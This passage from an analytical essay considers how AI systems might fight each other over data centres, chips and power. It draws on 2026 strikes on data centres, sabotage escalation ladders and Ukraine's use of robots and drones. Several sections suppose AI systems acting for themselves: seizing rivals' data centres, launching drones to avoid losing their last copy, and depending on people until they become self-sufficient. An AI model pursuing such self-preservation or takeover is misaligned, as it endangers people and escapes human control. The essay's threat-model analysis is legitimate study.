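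The comparison with bombers overstates the power of cyber operations in one way. Maschmeyer points out that bombers were shown to be able to destroy their targets in the Second World War, and scholars have since argued mostly about whether the destruction achieved political goals. Cyber operations haven't yet caused destruction on that scale. Bombers also became more powerful as engineers built better engines and larger bombs, and they could often get through even when the enemy knew they were coming. Hackers depend on flaws in the enemy's systems, and the enemy can use better technology to fix those flaws.

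In another way, the comparison may be too harsh. Bombed countries kept fighting partly because their people could move, rebuild and endure hardship. An AI system can't run without chips and electricity, so Douhet's idea of winning by striking the enemy's vital centres might suit a war between AI systems better than it suited wars between nations. But those centres would be data centres and power stations, and so far bombs have disabled such places for much longer than hackers have.

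## When would a conflict between AI systems need physical force?

How much physical force an AI system would need against a rival depends on its target and on whether it is trying to use that target or only to keep the rival from using it. Bombs have usually kept power stations out of action for longer than hackers have, but a long blackout would not help a system that is only trying to copy its rival's weights.

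| What is at stake | What a cyber operation can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and research data | Copy or delete them on any machine it can reach | Reach a drive with no network connection |
| Running machines | Take them over and run the attacker's software | Stop someone in the building from switching them off |
| Chips | Use them from a distance | Move or guard them |
| Electricity | Shut down part of a grid, so far for hours | Keep engineers from restoring it |
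| Factories and land | Halt production | Occupy the site or keep others out |

Suppose one AI system hacks into a rival's data centre and loads its own weights onto the chips. It can now use the chips without having damaged them, but the rival's owner can send a technician to unplug the network cables. To keep the chips for more than a few hours, the intruder has to win over the people on the site or force them out. If the site had no staff and the rival had no robots there, the intruder could hold the chips almost as securely by remote control as by occupying the building. So the more a system automates its data centres, the more it can lose to an attack through the network alone.

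It is easier to stop a rival from using its chips than to seize them. Mint's *Decoded* notes that damage to the power distribution or cooling can disable a data centre even if the servers survive. An AI data centre costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, largely because of the chips, according to an estimate in *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. An attacker that hoped to capture the chips later could destroy the substation outside and leave most of that value intact. The argument that physical war would ruin the hardware AI systems run on is therefore much stronger for a missile strike on the building than for a strike on its power supply.

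*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) suggests that AI could cause more conflict over data centres, chip factories and raw materials. A network attack can disrupt all of these but can't hold any of them for long. The paper also suggests that AI infrastructure might make war more tempting, because an attacker might do substantial harm by hitting only data centres.

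### Wiped software and wrecked transformers

An intruder could shut down a data centre by erasing all its software, including the model weights, and drones could do the same by destroying the transformers that supply it with power from the grid.

The staff at the wiped site can reinstall everything if they have a clean backup, as Ukraine's election commission did after it was hacked. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites attacks that destroyed files at South Korean banks in 2013 and at Sony in 2014, from which every victim recovered in an "inconsequential" time. Without a backup, the owner loses the weights and has to train the model again.

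A site without transformers still has its software and chips, but it can't run them until it gets new equipment or another source of power. Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order. The nearest real case is the Amazon data centres in the Gulf that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026, which were still mostly offline more than six months later. They had also suffered fire, water and structural damage, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if a site lost only its transformers.

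An attacker could try to get the same result by wiping a site repeatedly. If each wipe shuts the site down for two weeks, a long outage compared with the cases above, the attacker has to succeed 13 times in a row to keep it down for six months. With a 90 per cent chance of success each time, it would manage this about 25 per cent of the time. In practice its chances would probably fall with each attempt, since the owner would repair whatever flaw the attacker had just used.

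However, the drones don't destroy the backups. An owner with chips elsewhere can load the weights onto them and carry on, just as an owner with a backup drive can restart a wiped site. To stop a rival with both spare copies and spare chips, an attacker would probably have to combine network attacks with physical force.

### Strikes on commercial data centres in 2026

Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel opened their campaign against Iran. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. On 2 March it attributed the damage to drones, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Drones directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. AWS reported structural damage,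 power disruption, and water damage from putting out fires. It expected recovery to be "prolonged" because the damage was physical, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Banks, businesses and government bodies relied on the services that failed.

AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate facilities, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole region offline. In updates of 15 September, quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), AWS said it could not restore any data held only in the Bahrain region, where the damage had exceeded what its spare capacity could withstand. It also stopped trying to recover data held only in one of the three Emirati zones, while work continued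 on the other two.

Those losses show that a drone strike can destroy data as permanently as a cyberattack can, if the only copy is in the building. Most customers had already moved, many of them by restoring backups in other regions. They could do this because Amazon had working data centres elsewhere, so a system that ran on a single site could not have done the same.

Iran also claimed in July that it had destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, though the cloud service there had already been offline for months. Its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they considered targets. CNN counted at least five data centres in the Gulf that Iran or the United States had attacked, according to 聯合新聞網's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險* (2026).

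Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centres in the autumn. On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv site belonging to MiroHost, a web-hosting company. The attack affected only about one customer in 20, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (2026). Datagroup, a telecoms company, lost a data centre to a Russian ballistic missile on 19 October and said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Russia's defence ministry has claimed many more such strikes, most recently in Dnipro on 2 December, though the extent of the damage there was unknown when CNews published *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026).

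In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company. The centres housed three of its supercomputers, which used American A100 chips. Oleg Shakirov, a researcher on cyber policy, says in mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026) that Russia would struggle to replace the equipment, because it has to import most of it under sanctions and compete with buyers worldwide. He adds that nobody knows how bad the damage was, but two of the sites were still offline when he spoke. Ukraine then struck a large data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. An executive said the attack had not affected operations, which is plausible because, according to Mint, the site was still under construction.

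In both wars, governments used drones and missiles to shut down an enemy's computing. That counts against the idea that conflict over compute would be purely cyber. But all these governments were already at war, so they had little left to lose by using force, and none of them was trying to capture the chips. An AI system that wanted to take over a rival's data centre would have more reason to avoid force.

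### Sabotage in rising steps

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, is a plan for rivalry between states that are not yet fighting. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system. It could lose control and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Its rivals can't accept either outcome, so they will sabotage the project before it is finished. Once every state understands this, none should expect a rush to build superintelligence to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

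Their example of an escalation ladder begins with espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages. The next step is covert sabotage, in which spies steal weights, insiders tamper with training data, and hackers spoil a training run or make chips fail more often. If that isn't enough, the attacker can openly delete code or use cyberattacks to disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. It would bomb data centres or power plants only after these steps. The last step is a wider conflict in which it threatens things unrelated to AI.

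Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are "likely unnecessary" and want states to improve their cyber weapons to avoid such strikes. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a victim may mistake sabotage for bad luck.

That secrecy helps an attacker that wants to delay a project but, as with other hidden cyber attacks, it doesn't help deter one. A developer might also blame a rival for an accidental bug and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state to make it widely known that it is ready to sabotage others, so that nobody misreads an attack. A developer would then know that sabotage is possible, but that wouldn't help it work out whether a particular failure was sabotage.

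It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state should expect to lose its project if any one rival finds the risk unacceptable. The most nervous rival therefore sets the limit for everyone. If five rivals watch a harmless project and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one attacks is about 41 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of each other's data centres. AI inspectors might one day check the code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, though they acknowledge that this idea is speculative. Even a good inspection might not reassure rivals for long, because an owner can switch many of the chips from serving customers to training a new model.

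A state might also try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried site would be hard to cool and very hard to expand. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it afterwards. These seem like good reasons to doubt that a state could secretly bury the world's largest supercomputer in time to win a race. They are less convincing for a smaller site that only has to survive drones. Since the Iranian attacks, Emirati officials have considered building underground.

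MiroHost kept most of its customers online because it had capacity in three other countries, and an AI system could spread its running copies in the same way. Training is harder to spread out because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Hendrycks and colleagues mention in passing that AI development may one day need less centralisation and less computing power, and suggest that inspections could help if it does. An attacker would then have to find many small sites instead of one large one, which would make both hacking and bombing less reliable.

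Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on what each step of escalation means and build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill fewer people. These measures might help two governments that both want to avoid a war, but they would do less for two AI systems acting for themselves, because a data centre could be the most valuable thing either system had.

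### From a hacked network to a missile

States have rarely answered a cyber attack with force. Borghard and Lonergan cite a survey of cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, in which most responses were to minor attacks and were usually at about the same level as the attack. NotPetya cost an estimated $10 billion worldwide, including $300 million each for the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx, but no country treated it as an act of war.

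They think this restraint comes largely from how cyber weapons work. A state that wants to retaliate may have no way into any target that matters. The head of US Cyber Command said in 2019 that its capabilities rarely lasted six months, whereas a guided bomb might stay usable for 5 to 15 years. Each exchange also uses up ways in, and tempers can cool while both sides look for new ones.

A state with a cyberweapon ready may still prefer not to use it, because an attack can reveal the intruder and end its chance to keep spying. That is a lot to give up, since gathering intelligence on a target can take a hundred times as much effort as the attack itself.

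Cyber attacks also usually do too little harm to justify a missile strike. Borghard and Lonergan knew of nobody who had died as a direct result of one. To estimate how bad one could be, they looked at Hurricane Sandy, which left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, some of them for weeks. Long outages caused about 50 of the storm's 159 deaths in the United States. A cyber attack that did as much damage to the grid would be a disaster, but it might still kill fewer people than a limited bombing campaign.

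They found two cases in which a state did respond with force. In 2015 the United States used drones against Islamic State hackers, and in 2019 Israel bombed Hamas's cyber operatives. Neither response escalated the wider conflict. Both targets were armed groups with little ability to strike back, so these cases provide little evidence about what would happen between equals. Rivera and colleagues' war games add only weak evidence that cyber attacks don't lead to more force.

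The data-centre strikes of 2026 aren't examples of this kind of escalation either. Iran was retaliating for air strikes. Before Ukraine hit Yandex, Russia had repeatedly struck Ukrainian data centres, and a senior official told mitk.am that Ukraine wanted to show it could do the same.

### Would AI systems show the same restraint?

Faster hacking could make physical force either less or more likely. Borghard and Lonergan consider the danger of physical retaliation greatest when the stakes are high and a state wants to escalate but has no effective cyber weapon. An AI system that could find a new way into a network within hours would seldom be in that position. However, faster hacking would also nearly eliminate the pauses in which tensions can ease, and people would have less time to step in.

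Physical weapons would still impose some delay. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes more than five hours to cover 1,000 kilometres, while a ballistic missile takes about ten minutes. An owner may be able to recall a drone in flight but cannot recall a ballistic missile.

The delay helps only if someone is free to use it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) imagines governments that write their red lines into the software of huge drone fleets to look tough. When one fleet crosses a line, another attacks automatically and crosses a further line, until nobody can stop the war without seeming weak. This is a story rather than a forecast, and a government could avoid it by requiring a person to approve each step. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a pressure that would be harder to remove. If a side's military AI is powerful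 but easy to destroy, that side may feel it has to use the AI before losing it. A system that detected an intruder near the controls of its only data centre might launch its drones while it still could.

Of the reasons for restraint, the small harm that cyber attacks do would probably apply least to conflict between AI systems. States have put up with hacking because they could recover from it. An AI system about to lose its last copy could not expect to recover, and it might not matter to the system at all that no person had been hurt.

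Fear of a rival's sudden lead could have a similar effect. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Both would have risked enormous numbers of lives, whereas a strike on a remote data centre might kill nobody.

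The choice between a cyber and a physical attack would depend on how long the attacker needed to delay its rival. If the rival was three months from finishing a training run that would put it permanently ahead, wiping its software and delaying it by two weeks would change very little. Destroying its power supply might stop it for half a year. An attacker wouldn't need physical force if it could secretly spoil the run every time the rival restarted it, but it would have to stay hidden for as long as the rival kept trying.

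## Can machine forces fight without human operators?

An AI system would need people, or machines that could operate without them, to wreck a rival's power supply or occupy its data centre. Ukraine has attacked Russian positions several times with machines instead of infantry, so its war is the best available test of how far machines can replace soldiers. In almost every documented case, people steered the machines from a safer place behind the front.

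### Attacks without infantry

In December 2024 a Ukrainian National Guard brigade called Khartiia announced that it had carried out a fully robotic attack near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. The attack used dozens of machines at once. Some ground robots carried machine guns or explosives and others laid or cleared mines, while drones watched the battlefield, dropped bombs or flew into their targets. The brigade's spokesman said that dispersed crews coordinated the attack from a second line and had to plan their radio frequencies carefully, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* (2024).

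The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that the attack destroyed Russian positions, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones*. But most of the public information comes from the brigade. It said one aim was to see how Russian troops would react. David Axe, a journalist who covers the war's robots, wrote in Forbes' *Ukrajinska jedinica koja se sastoji isključivo od robota* that it was unclear whether the brigade had even tried to hold the positions.

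In summer 2025 two Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region surrendered to ground robots and drones. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that a pilot controlled the machines from miles behind the front. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the mission, told the reporters that no enemy position had ever been captured this way before and that this one fell "without a single shot being fired". The reporters write that it is hard to corroborate his claim that this was the first time.

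Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes a video of the attack, which used explosives but may not have involved gunfire. A drone dropped a bomb, then a robot carrying 30 kilograms of explosives rushed in and exploded while the other robots waited. The Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. This was probably the surrender of the previous summer, so listing the two separately would count one operation twice. Deccan Herald connects his statement to that surrender, and an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews says he may have meant the same attack. The article also says that nobody had independently verified his claim.

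Robots played a much larger part in Operation Vivaldi, a counter-offensive near Lyman by Ukraine's Third Army Corps. The corps announced on 14 October 2026 that the operation was over, and its commander, Andriy Biletsky, said it had recovered 277 square kilometres, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026). Operators drove robots up to Russian positions, fired the robots' grenade launchers and then blew the robots up inside the fortifications. The corps also says robots cleared mines from 30 kilometres of routes in one sector. They finished one very difficult stretch in two nights, a job that would have taken two companies of engineers a week, according to *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*.

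These are the corps' own figures, and the corps never claimed that the robots took the ground alone. Biletsky said that drones and robots went ahead of the infantry. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) gives most of the credit to soldiers who rode in on armoured trucks and held the ground. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) also describes robots working with infantry and other traditional forces rather than replacing them. Vivaldi is good evidence that robots can help an army advance, but it doesn't show that they could have taken the ground without soldiers.

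### The 28 robots near Lyman

About two weeks after Vivaldi ended, Ukraine may have attempted the largest robot assault of the war. Russian military bloggers published footage of what they said was an attack by 28 ground robots. Eighteen each carried two anti-tank grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives. The bloggers said Russian troops spotted the robots and stopped them with drones. Russian sources quoted in Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* said the robots had no air cover.

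As of 6 November, Defence24 had found no confirmation from the Ukrainian command. It also leaves open whether Ukrainian infantry and drones were involved, so even the claim that no soldiers took part is uncertain.

Accounts differ on where and when this happened. Defence24 cites a Ukrainian website that dates the fight to 28 October, and it cites analysts who link the footage to the Lyman sector. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, puts the attack near the village of Druzheliubivka in the Kharkiv region, on or shortly before 30 October. He treats the attack as confirmed and says the Russian drones won. He adds that the footage doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to attack.

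If the Russian account is right, the robots failed because slow vehicles in the open are easy to hit from the air, and more autonomy might not have saved them. Nobody has reported that these robots chose their own routes or targets, so the attack probably needed many drivers, even if it needed no infantry.

### What most ground robots do

Ukraine's ground-robot missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 11,028 in April, 19,935 in July and 31,398 in October, according to defence ministry figures in Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The ministry describes all of October's missions as supply or evacuation, but Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the "vast majority" were simple supply runs and that robots also carry out strikes, scout, and lay and clear mines.

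Ukraine uses ground robots for combat far less often than for other missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that soldiers have carried out dozens of assaults with armed robots, and more than 111,000 missions of all kinds between January and August. Even 99 assaults would be fewer than one mission in a thousand.

Some reports make the missions sound more like combat. Deccan Herald attributes the 9,000 or so missions in March to armed robots, and UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* refers to more than 20,000 "combat missions" in the first three months of the year. Both numbers are close to the ministry's totals for those months, so they probably include thousands of deliveries of food and ammunition.

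The ministry's own figures don't fully match either. Its monthly figures for March to September add up to about 124,000 missions, but it also reports almost 168,000 supply missions by ground robots for the same months, according to UA.News' *У вересні Mission Control зафіксувала понад 1,8 млн результатів виконаних місій* (2026). The monthly figures may include only missions that the ministry has verified. On either count, ground robots do a small part of the uncrewed work. Drone crews reported over 3 million strike missions in that period, about 18 for every supply mission by a ground robot.

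How far robots have replaced people depends on the job. A battalion commander said in November 2026 that robots handled about 80 per cent of the Third Army Corps' frontline supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). But robots carry out at most 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). An officer in one marine brigade said that robots sent to fetch wounded soldiers failed to reach them four times out of five. Such failures are more serious in evacuation than in supply because a wounded soldier may die before another robot arrives.

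Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The losses are uncertain, because the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally is only 3,213 for the whole war. If the claim about supply runs is true, Russia could fall back on people when it ran short of robots, which an AI system with no human soldiers could not do.

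### Remote control, terminal guidance and autonomy

A remotely controlled machine sends video to a pilot, who steers it and decides when to attack. Software can take over some of this work without taking over all of it:

| Step in an attack | Remotely controlled drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Fully autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to the area | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Find and choose a target | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
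| Steer the last few hundred metres | Pilot | Software | Software |

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to between 100 and 1,000 metres from the target and marks it on the screen. The software then finds the same object in each new camera image and steers the drone towards it. From that point the drone doesn't need the pilot's signal. This helps because pilots often lose contact in the last few hundred metres. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and jamming is usually strongest near the things it protects.

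CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, the average number of drones a crew needs for each hit falls from between six and seven to between one and two. Breaking Defense's *Air Warfare* (2025) estimates a smaller improvement, with guided drones three or four times as likely to hit. Both are wartime estimates, and the technology may not account for the whole difference, because crews may save the better drones for easier or more important targets.

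Terminal guidance lets the same number of pilots destroy several times as many targets, but it doesn't replace them. CSIS found no system in Ukraine that ran the whole sequence from searching for a target to striking it. Terminal guidance was also rare at first. By early 2025, about 10,000 of Ukraine's nearly two million drones had it, according to Breaking Defense, and the army wanted it on at least half the drones it bought that year.

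### Has anyone gone further since?

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's report, told Nover for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that nobody was using "killer robots" in Ukraine yet. A year later, in The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, she discussed her claim that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. The most likely candidate is the V2U, the Russian drone that reportedly chooses its own targets.

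Less ambitious software is spreading. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides had the necessary technology but didn't use it widely. He expected that to change within 18 months. Another said that existing systems were autonomous for particular tasks, such as tracking a target or helping a pilot navigate.

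The clearest advance on the ground is a supply run by Ukraine's Lava regiment, in which a robot covered 20 kilometres near the front. Software drove it for 93 per cent of the way, according to *93% of route without operator*. By the regiment's own account, an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres, although UNIAN reports that the robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. Another robot had already scanned the route with a laser to make a three-dimensional map, and shelling could soon make such a map out of date.

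The regiment wants one person to supervise several robots and drive only when one needs help. Suppose that each robot needs help 7 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more would need help at once about 4 per cent of the time in a group of five, and about 15 per cent of the time in a group of ten. But robots in one convoy would tend to get into trouble together, for example in an ambush, when leaving any of them waiting would be most dangerous.

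UNN's *Ukraine used combat robots against the Russian army in Donbas* (2026) reports the Third Army Corps' claim that during Vivaldi its heavy drones carried explosive robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, where the robots moved "independently", looked for targets and attacked them. If software chose those targets, this was an autonomous ground attack. But the corps may have meant only that the robots drove themselves after the drones released them, while pilots watched through the robots' cameras. That seems more likely, because Zinkevych, who commands robots in the same corps, had said a few months earlier that a human must always make the final decision. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* also warns that people often call machines autonomous when they only follow programmed steps.

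### Why full autonomy is harder on the ground

A flying drone can pass over most obstacles, but a ground robot has to detect mud, wire, craters and fallen trees, often with a camera less than a metre above the ground. It also has to determine whether tall grass hides a ditch. If it gets stuck, it stays there until somebody recovers it or a drone destroys it.

Telling friends from enemies is also difficult, because soldiers on both sides wear camouflage, hide and sometimes use captured equipment. Suppose a robot near its own lines sees 95 friendly soldiers for every five enemies, and classifies each person correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would label about five of the friendly soldiers and about five of the enemies as enemies. If it shot everyone it labelled an enemy, about half of them would be on its own side. A robot deep in enemy territory would make fewer of these mistakes, but it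 might meet more civilians.

An autonomous robot would also need to recognise surrender. The two Russians who gave up in 2025 wrote their message on cardboard, and the people watching the video understood it. Software could probably learn to read such a sign, but people surrender in many ways, and some soldiers only pretend to. The robots also couldn't search or guard prisoners, which may be why the two men had to walk to Ukrainian lines.

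Conflict between AI systems might avoid some of these problems. Around an isolated data centre with no people nearby, a robot could treat any machine that didn't send the right identification code as an enemy, without having to account for civilians or surrender. But the rival AI could try to steal the code. If it succeeded, the defending robots might ignore an attack or shoot at each other, so the defending AI would need good cyber defences to use its robots safely.

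### Why jamming encourages autonomy

Russian jammers can interfere with the radio and satellite signals that connect a robot to its operator, and hills and trees often block radio signals to ground vehicles. Axe adds that Starlink, the satellite internet service, is subject to limits set by its owner, SpaceX. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, but it catches on trees and stones and breaks. Ukrainian crews therefore often give a robot several kinds of link, so that if one fails another can take over.

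Autonomy is a more complete answer to jamming. A machine that can finish its task alone doesn't need a link to an operator for most of the journey. Jamming can still block satellite navigation, but the machine can navigate by comparing camera images of the ground with a stored map. The Strategist reports that terminal guidance already makes Ukrainian drones less vulnerable to jamming, and so harder to stop, more than 100 kilometres behind the front. As one side gets better at jamming, the other has more reason to take people out of the control loop, even if its software still makes mistakes that a pilot wouldn't.

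A robot with no communication link would also be harder for a rival to hack during a mission. But the AI system that sent it couldn't call it back or warn it that the situation had changed. An AI system might accept this if it considered hacking a greater risk than mistakes. One trying to keep a conflict limited probably would not, because a robot that can't receive a ceasefire order could restart the fighting.

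### Fighters and their uncrewed companions

AI has gone further in the air, partly because the sky contains fewer obstacles and bystanders. In a DARPA contest in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The program had an advantage because the simulator gave it exact information about the pilot's position, which real sensors often can't provide, and because it made risky head-on gun attacks that pilots aren't allowed to practise.

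In September 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A didn't have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA hasn't said who won. The test shows that software can maneuver a fighter at close range, where quick reactions matter most, but not that it can run a mission in which it must decide which aircraft are hostile and whether to attack them.

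The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed that October. Anduril said nobody on the ground was flying its aircraft with a stick and throttle. In February 2026, the YFQ-42A flew with another company's mission software while a person on the ground sent it commands. In these tests, people gave the aircraft instructions instead of flying them directly.

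In December 2025, Boeing's MQ-28, an uncrewed aircraft developed in Australia, shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile. It was flying with two crewed aircraft, and a person aboard one of them oversaw the attack. The engineers chose to keep that person involved, so the test doesn't show that the MQ-28 needed help. But shooting down a target drone in a planned test is much easier than fighting an enemy who jams, hides and shoots back.

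Machines may therefore be able to fight each other in the air without pilots well before they can take a village without soldiers. In an attack on a data centre, aircraft alone might be enough to destroy the transformers, but capturing the chips would require machines that could get into the building and stay there.

### Can a robot hold ground?

In late 2025 the Third Army Corps said that a single ground robot with a machine gun had held off Russian troops for 45 days. Kottasová and colleagues report that it needed only light maintenance and recharging every two days. The robot may have replaced the soldiers in the firing position, but people presumably still operated, charged and maintained it.

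Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots, like tanks without infantry, would probably struggle to hold territory. Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them. When robots clear a trench, soldiers have to follow to hold it, or at least to change the batteries.

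Both accounts could be accurate if the robot that lasted 45 days was unusual. Even with a 5 per cent daily chance of loss, only one in ten robots would survive that long. The corps had good reason to publicise its longest-lasting robot rather than the others. That robot may also have been well hidden or faced weak opponents, and we can't infer from one success how often others failed.

People hold a position by staying alert for long periods, repairing what breaks and dealing with unexpected problems. Axe argued after the Lyptsi attack that a distant operator finds it hard to keep watching a quiet trench through a robot's sensors. Autonomous software would help with this because boredom doesn't affect it, but it wouldn't help with a jammed gun, a broken track or an enemy soldier hiding in a cellar.

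Stopping an enemy from using ground is easier than occupying it. Drones already make it extremely dangerous for anyone to move within about 20 kilometres of the front, including in places that neither army occupies. Machines could keep a rival's robots away from a power station in the same way, if they had enough replacements. But they would also keep repair crews away, so this works better for a side that wants the station to stay broken than for one that wants to run it.

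Ukraine plans to keep using soldiers. Zinkevych, who commands robots and so had good reason to be optimistic about them, said in April 2026 that his unit aimed to replace a third of its infantry with drones and robots that year. That would leave two thirds in place.

A data centre would be easier for robots to hold than a trench. It has level floors, known entrances and mains electricity, so the robots could charge themselves and use detailed maps of the building. Their main weakness would be the power supply, because cutting it would stop the chips at once and the robots when their batteries ran out.

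## What would AI systems still need from people?

Robots guarding a data centre could recharge themselves from the building's power supply, but someone would still have to replace worn motors, reload guns and keep the power station running. Maintaining and supplying a large military drone takes far more people than flying it does.

### The crew behind one drone

The US Air Force needs four aircraft and 108 people to keep one Predator or Reaper drone over an area day and night, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021). Forty-nine of them work in a control centre, which may be on another continent, and 59 at the airfield. The 108 include 13 pilots and 13 sensor operators, who take turns. If software did all the work of those 26, the Air Force would still need the other 82, most of them mechanics.

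That count leaves out the analysts who study the video. With them, the total is often about 170, according to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report for the Pentagon. It attributes the high number partly to demand, because planners expected 20 of these round-the-clock patrols but commanders came to want 85. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* gives the board's breakdown for a Predator patrol, which includes 76 maintenance staff and 52 analysts. Pilots and sensor operators make up less than 15 per cent.

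These figures are old, and AI could now do much of the analysts' work. Automatic take-off and landing, which the US Army already uses, would replace six of the people at the airfield. Maintenance is harder to automate. CSIS mentions robot mechanics only as a possibility, and says that engineers may have to design aircraft that robots can maintain. A cheap attack drone that flies once needs hardly any maintenance, but a factory has to build a new one for every flight.

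### Mines, chip factories and power stations

None of these counts includes the people who make the fuel, missiles and spare parts. This table gives a rough idea of how much of each step machines do in 2026, and what would probably fail first if people stopped work:

| Step | What machines already do | What would probably fail first |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Drive trucks and trains at some large mines | Blasting and repairs |
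| Chip making | Process silicon wafers and carry them around the factory | Adjusting faulty machines; deliveries of chemicals |
| Power generation | Balance supply and demand; run many wind and solar farms with nobody on site | Fuel deliveries; repairs after storms |
| Transport | Drive taxis in some cities and lorries on a few routes | Loading; rescuing vehicles that break down |
| Assembly | Weld car bodies and place parts on circuit boards | Fitting cables; clearing jams |
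| Arming | Very little outside ammunition factories | Fitting explosives and loading weapons |
| Repair | Detect some parts that are about to fail | Replacing them |

These failures would happen at very different speeds. Parts of the grid might go down within days, while a data centre with electricity and a store of spare parts could run for years without new chips. So in a war of a few weeks, an AI system would need people or robots to supply power, repair machines and load weapons, but it would need the rest of the supply chain, including mines and chip factories, only if the war lasted much longer.

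### A reason to spare people

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post on Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes a test for when this dependence would end. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

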